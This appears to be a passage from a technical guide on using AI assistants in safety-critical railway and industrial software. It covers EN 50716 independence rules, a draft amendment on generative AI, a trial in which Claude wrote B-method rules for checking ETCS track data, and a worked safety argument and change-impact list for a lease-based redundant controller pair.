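The independence rules in EN 50716 are meant to make it less likely that people in different roles share a misconception. They also protect safety judgements from commercial pressure. The people who verify or validate software must not have written its requirements, designed it or programmed it. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator must not report to the project manager. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team also judges the software.

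Only a person, group or organization can hold one of these roles, and the supplier must record the names of the people assigned to them. A second language model therefore can't serve as the independent verifier. If the designer and the verifier are different people but use the same assistant, they could follow every rule and still accept the same misreading of "if the heartbeats stop, the backup takes over". The project should record which assistant each of them used, and the verifier should write down the expected behaviour before asking an assistant anything.

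### Guidance on generative AI

In April 2026 the rail committee circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), with comments due by 26 June. The draft adds guidance on generative AI but no new technical requirements. The committee's reason, given in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), is that standards for AI in safety-critical fields such as rail are still at an early stage.

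The draft text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* clarifies that the "not recommended" rating for AI applies to software that runs on the railway, not to the tools that help develop it. A tool in any of the three classes can include AI, so its class still depends on the effects its errors can have. For cloud tools whose language models keep changing, the draft advises teams to record the model version and consider keeping local copies.

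Recent proposals for AI rules in aviation mostly concern AI inside aviation systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI for later, so they don't settle how to treat an assistant that writes a TLA+ model. An engineer would have to apply the existing rules for tools.

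### A trial on train-control data

The most relevant trial in a regulated industry comes from CLEARSY, a French company that sells formal-methods tools. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes using Claude to help check data for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which tells trains how far and how fast they may go. Errors in such data are dangerous. In 2019 a French high-speed train under ETCS went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h, and the investigators recommended using formal-proof tools, among others, to evaluate how such data is validated.

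Claude wrote 82 rules in the language of the B method, which is based on set theory and logic. One rule requires balises, the transponders fixed to the track, to be at least five metres apart within a group. CLEARSY's Data Solver, a certified T2 tool, then checks the track data against the rules. People must also review each rule, because the solver doesn't check whether the rules themselves are correct. Distances are in centimetres, so a rule that required a distance of 5 instead of 500 would allow balises five centimetres apart.

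The team tried 42 of the rules on a track layout with deliberate errors. The solver found violations of seven rules, each matching a planted error, and 28 rules passed. The other seven didn't apply, such as a rule about loops on a layout without any. The solver reports such rules separately, which prevents one kind of vacuous pass. Lecomte and Germain don't say how many errors they planted, so the detection rate is unknown.

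In the main example of the safeguards at work, the railway simulator refused to load one of Claude's scenarios because it had no checksum. This doesn't show that the simulator would reject a dangerous scenario with a correct checksum. Reviewers and tools did catch more serious mistakes, including rules that confused a position on one section of track with a position on the whole network.

The trial is at an early stage. This method could check 43 of the 147 rules in the relevant ETCS specifications, and the team had written 22 of those 43. Claude's other 60 rules cover engineering guidelines and internal consistency. The results of the human review are not yet available. The trial also uses fixed data, so it provides no evidence about how well Claude models messages, delays and crashes.

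Work on medical devices and cars has focused on safety documents. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites studies of language models for failure analysis in radiation oncology and for writing a safety case for Baidu's self-driving software. For distributed behaviour, the published evidence on assistants comes mainly from databases, consensus libraries such as etcd's, and network software. That evidence can help a railway or refinery choose a method, but it isn't a record of successful use in either industry.

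### An argument for the controller pair

Suppose the team has dealt with every objection in its review of the lease design. When the switch lets the primary resume, it now also renews the lease. The top claim is that the two controllers never drive the equipment at the same time. A short version of the argument could look like this, with invented evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
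|---|---|---|---|
| The design never has both controllers on | Complete TLC search, checked proof, deliberate-fault tests | The switch keeps one correct record of the leaseholder | A fault that nobody modelled |
| The code follows the design | Matching logs from the test rig, including runs in which the primary resumes | The logs record what really happened | An order of events that no run produced |
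| The primary releases the equipment before its lease expires | Measured shutdown times and clock errors | Neither gets worse with age or heat | A processor that stalls |
| "Off" means that no commands reach the equipment | Wiring inspection, measurements at the terminals | Nobody bypasses the outputs | A stuck relay, or manual control during maintenance |

TLA+ provides most of the evidence for the first claim, part of it for the second, and none for the other two.

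The third claim depends on arithmetic that the model leaves out because it has no clock. Let the primary stop itself a time `Tp` after sending its last successful renewal, and let it need at most `S` to release the equipment. The switch frees the lease a time `Ts` after receiving that renewal. Each clock may run fast or slow by a fraction `r`. The worst case is a slow clock in the primary and a fast one in the switch, so the design is safe if:

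```
Tp / (1 - r) + S  <  Ts / (1 + r)
```

If `Tp` is 300 milliseconds, `Ts` is 400 milliseconds and the clock error is 0.1%, the primary must release the equipment in less than 99.3 milliseconds. The primary must also start counting when it sends the renewal. If it started when the reply arrived, its period could begin after the switch's, and the delay would reduce the margin.

A longer lease would make this claim safer but would delay the takeover. If the primary crashes just after renewing, the lease lasts up to 400.4 milliseconds after the switch receives the renewal. That leaves less than 100 milliseconds of the 500-millisecond limit for message delays and for the backup to start. The limit belongs to a separate claim, that the plant always has a controller, and that claim needs its own argument.

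A hardware fault can keep the primary on even if the arithmetic is correct. A stalled processor won't run the code that shuts the primary down, so the design probably needs a separate watchdog circuit that cuts the outputs. A relay can also stick closed after the software has switched the primary off. The team could add both faults to the model, but TLA+ has no probabilities, so TLC could show only that the faults lead to danger. The team would need hardware failure data to judge whether they are rare enough.

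People also do things that the model doesn't include. A technician might force the backup on by hand during maintenance, or restart the switch and erase its record of the leaseholder. The plant engineer has to find out which of these actions the equipment allows. The team can then add them to the model as steps, prevent them physically, or cover them with a procedure.

An assistant can usefully search the finished argument for gaps. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), on automatic review of such arguments, cites work on using language models to find defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. The team loses only the time it takes to dismiss a false defeater. But if the assistant finds no defeaters, the team shouldn't cite that as evidence of safety.

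### What to repeat after a change

Under EN 50716, the team must analyse a change's effects before anyone authorizes it, and list what needs fresh verification, validation and assessment. It must also consider several changes together, because small ones can add up to a need for a complete retest. For the controller pair, the list might be:

| Change | What the team must repeat |
|---|---|
| A shorter lease | The timing calculation and the tests on the rig |
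| New controller code | The tests, the comparison of logs with the model, and the review of any step the change affects |
| A different network switch | The list of faults, the timing measurements and the tests on the rig |
| A new version of TLC or TLAPS | The justification of the tool, and the checks themselves |
| A new assistant | Any work that relied on the old assistant's judgement |

The shorter lease shows why rerunning the formal checks isn't enough. Suppose the primary takes 60 milliseconds to release the equipment, and an engineer cuts the lease from 400 to 350 milliseconds to speed up the takeover. The limit on the release time falls from 99.3 to about 49.3 milliseconds, so both controllers can now be on together. The TLA+ model contains none of these numbers, so TLC and TLAPS would give the same results as before.

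A change of assistant matters less if the safety case never depended on trusting the old one. A proof that the checker accepted remains valid, and so does a property that the plant engineer and the specialist approved. But the team needs to repeat work that nobody else checked, such as an assistant's judgement that a rejected log was harmless. It should also archive the artefacts, the prompts and the version of the language model, because a developer may withdraw that version long before the plant closes. Before the new assistant drafts anything, the team should repeat the test with a design known to be unsafe.
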